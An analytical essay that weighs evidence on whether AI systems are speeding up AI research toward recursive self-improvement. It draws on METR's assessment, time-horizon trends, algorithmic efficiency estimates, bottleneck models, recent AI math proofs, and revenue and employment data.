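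thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, in which Claude approaches full automation of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027. Two data points allow many such forecasts. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 100% in early 2028, while an S-curve through the same points passes 90% by February 2027. If the last tasks are the hardest, both are too early.

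Staff estimates are even weaker evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these answers very little weight, because people had put little effort into them and individual gains do not add up to a company-wide gain. In a wider survey in May, METR (2026) found that people reported a median threefold speed-up but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew of its early 2025 trial, in which experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when they had actually taken 19% longer. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still misjudge their own speed.

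### How much progress comes from better methods

AI researchers can speed up a software loop only if better methods drive progress, since they cannot make more chips. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) suggests that they do. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outside estimates of that number had typically been too high.

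Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain in efficiency each year. In December 2025, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the gain was about sixfold a year, or one doubling every 4.6 months. Such estimates divide what a model can do by the computing power that outsiders think went into it. If outsiders have overestimated the computing power that went into recent models, as Kaplan says, efficiency has improved faster than they calculated.

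Some of that improvement came from adding a new stage of training. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and its loss measures how badly the model does, so lower is better. Reinforcement learning then trains the model on tasks such as coding and science problems. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news item, gives these figures from Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
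|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4o and o3, yet the index rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had by far the lowest loss but scored below both o1 and o3. Reinforcement learning therefore produced large gains that pretraining loss does not reflect.

This suggests another explanation for faster progress. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but has improved quickly since GPT-5.3. A company that improves both stages of training will progress faster than one that improves only one, whether people or AI do the research. Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement. The explanation also doesn't directly apply to METR's 80%, which concerns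 Anthropic, but it shows how progress can speed up without a feedback loop.

### What a doubled pace demands of researchers

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. She treats a model's ability as the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Ability therefore grows at the rate c + a, where c is the growth rate of computing power and a is that of efficiency. If AI doubles this total rate while c stays the same, efficiency must grow at 2a + c, which is 2 + c/a times its old rate.

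The factor is 3 if the two used to grow equally fast and 2.5 if efficiency grew twice as fast. If efficiency already dominated, as Kaplan says, the factor is only a little above 2.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, which makes progress proportional to the square root of labour. Making efficiency improve 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises her estimate to about 10 times as much.

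Her figure is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, but METR had good reasons to distrust the staff's number, so the agreement is little evidence for hers. By the bottleneck formula, all research labour can speed up tenfold only if AI helps with at least 90% of it. This could be consistent with Claude leading only 26%, since staff told METR that AI mostly assists them.

### Time horizons

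The best-known measure of AI's ability to do such work is METR's time horizon. METR gives an AI agent tasks that human experts have also attempted, and finds the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. An agent with a one-hour horizon completes about half the tasks that take an expert an hour, though it may need only a few minutes itself.

The original suite had 170 tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that 66 of them were single steps that take a person thirty seconds or less, and only seven were complex AI research tasks of eight hours or more. METR found in 2025 that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months. After METR revised the suite, the online analysis *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It attributed the faster pace to the build-up of reinforcement learning and forecast that growth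 would slow in 2026 or 2027.

In January 2026, Cotra forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought this was far too low, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about twelve. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model solved nearly every task in the suite. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach about 68 hours by December, longer than almost any task METR had.

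Adding longer tasks is expensive. If METR wanted three experts to attempt a task requiring a month of full-time work, it would have to pay for about 480 hours to add one point to the chart. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

The trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could lengthen or shorten every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

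The horizon may not describe ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that real projects are much messier than benchmark tasks. He reports that, at an 80% success rate, the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. He had no comparable data from Anthropic, the company where METR found the acceleration.

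Even an infinite horizon would not mean unlimited intelligence. *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* describes an explanation by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Both people and AI systems do better when they have more time, but people have usually gained more from it. The horizon is roughly the point where people catch up. Suppose that a person scores 4 points on some kind of work after one hour and gains 2 more each time the hours double. An AI system scores 10 after one hour and gains less per doubling:

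| AI's gain per doubling of time | AI's score after 8 hours | Person's score after 8 hours | Time at which the person catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13 | 10 | 64 hours |
| 1.5 | 14.5 | 10 | 4,096 hours |
| 1.8 | 15.4 | 10 | about a billion hours |
| 2.0 | 16 | 10 | never |

The horizon goes from 64 hours to infinity while the AI system's score after a working day rises by only 3 points. A chart of horizons could therefore show growth to infinity in a finite time even while the underlying ability improves modestly and steadily.

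### Proofs, firms and jobs

Outside the AI companies, the largest effects have been in mathematics. Kahn reports that in October OpenAI published 722 papers, written by an unreleased model, on more than 370 open problems. Its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar question about fluid flow, had taken about 10,000 agents 88 hours. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

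These proofs show that AI can find ideas that generations of experts missed, an ability it would need to improve itself without people. METR points out that AI's progress on mathematics benchmarks did not speed up much in the same period, so an index built from benchmarks can miss real gains. But a computer can check a proof completely, and few research questions in AI can be checked that way. The proofs also do little to improve the next model. They relate most clearly to the singularity in the sense of a horizon, since Kahn reports that mathematicians may need months or years to understand what OpenAI published.

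Stripe found that the median company that joined Stripe in 2026 earned 50% more than the median 2025 newcomer had at the same stage. Better AI tools could explain this, but so could a change in who signs up. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts AI companies' own revenue growth at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in early 2026.

Much of that rise comes from the faster-growing company making up a larger share of the total. Todd notes that OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If a company with 90% of revenue grows 3.5-fold and one with 10% grows tenfold, the total grows 4.2-fold. The faster company then has 24% of the total, so the total grows 5.1-fold the next year, even though neither company has sped up. The total would show acceleration only if Anthropic kept its pace once it made up most of the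 revenue.

National employment shows no comparable break. HRD America reports that US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 and that payrolls fell by 6,000. Fortune reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies blamed on AI. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with roughly 1.7 million total layoffs and discharges a month. Hiring has stalled, which could be an early effect of AI, but a weak economy would also stall hiring. Productivity growth has also stayed near its postwar average.

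### What could still hold the loop back

O'Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that faster coding only moves the delay elsewhere, because every new idea still needs cluster time, power and clean data. METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and found none likely to block further progress within twelve months, but it said it was not confident, and it had changed its mind several times as more data came in.

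Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks a doubled pace rules out the strongest bottleneck arguments but leaves milder ones standing. An example shows why. Suppose that labour and experiments start out equally important, and that computing power for experiments stays fixed while AI multiplies the labour. The table shows how much faster methods would improve, depending on how well extra labour makes up for missing experiments:

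| Labour multiplied by | Poor substitute | Fair substitute | Cotra's assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 8.3 | 32 |
| No limit | 2 | 16 | no limit |

If Anthropic's overall progress is now twice as fast, its methods must be improving more than twice as fast, which is impossible under the assumptions in the "poor substitute" column. If the true speed-up is 1.4, its methods need to improve only about 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, and that column remains possible. The other two columns give similar results at today's labour estimate of about 10 but very different ones at 1,000. A company could therefore see a healthy acceleration now and still reach a ceiling later.

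Computing power for experiments can grow, but more slowly than software can improve. TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production at the end of 2024. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and expected this to more than double by 2030. The world can probably generate that much, but AI companies need it in particular places, and connecting a large site to the grid can take years. Limits on chip production and electricity would not stop a software loop that runs on existing chips, but they would slow the broader loops.

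The loop's generation time is a separate limit, and METR's public findings do not show whether it has fallen.

Tasks without a checkable answer, where Narayanan expects AI to lag, are the least understood obstacle. METR's index consists mostly of tasks that a program or marking scheme can score, so it may overstate progress on other tasks.

### Patel, Erdil and the shape of the curve

Forecasters disagree about how much these limits matter. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. On 13 November 2026 he said he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A main reason was the speed of progress in mathematics.

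Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. He had argued for long timelines in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. He argued there that research labour cannot replace computing power, so millions of artificial researchers would soon lack the computing power to run enough experiments. He also thought that AI lacked abilities that evolution had refined in people over a very long time, such as staying on course through open-ended work, and that reproducing them would take much more computing power.

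METR's findings are evidence against an early shortage of experiments, but they provide little evidence about 2030. The 2026 proofs don't settle the point about open-ended work either, because a proof has a definite goal. Patel's argument is strongest for research that a computer can check, while Erdil's is strongest for the rest of the economy. Davidson likewise became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating if computing power stayed fixed.

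The record so far is too short to show that acceleration continuing. Say that Anthropic made one unit of progress a year before October 2025. It could then have jumped to two units a year and stayed there, or its pace could have risen steadily from one unit a year to three:

| Months after October 2025 | Progress after a single jump | Progress with a steadily rising pace |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
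| 12 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 18 | 3.0 | 3.75 |
| 24 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

Both give two years' worth of progress by October 2026. In April they differ by a quarter of a unit, about three months of progress at the old rate, and Ord's objection shows that one unusual model can shift the estimate by more than that. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, which favours a rising pace, but the public cannot examine most of its evidence. Progress at one company has very probably sped up, but nobody outside the company can yet tell whether it is still speeding up.

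A one-time tenfold gain in labour would also gradually lose its effect, because each discovery makes the next one harder and Anthropic's human workforce grows at roughly its old rate. Progress would stay at twice the old pace only if AI's contribution kept growing.
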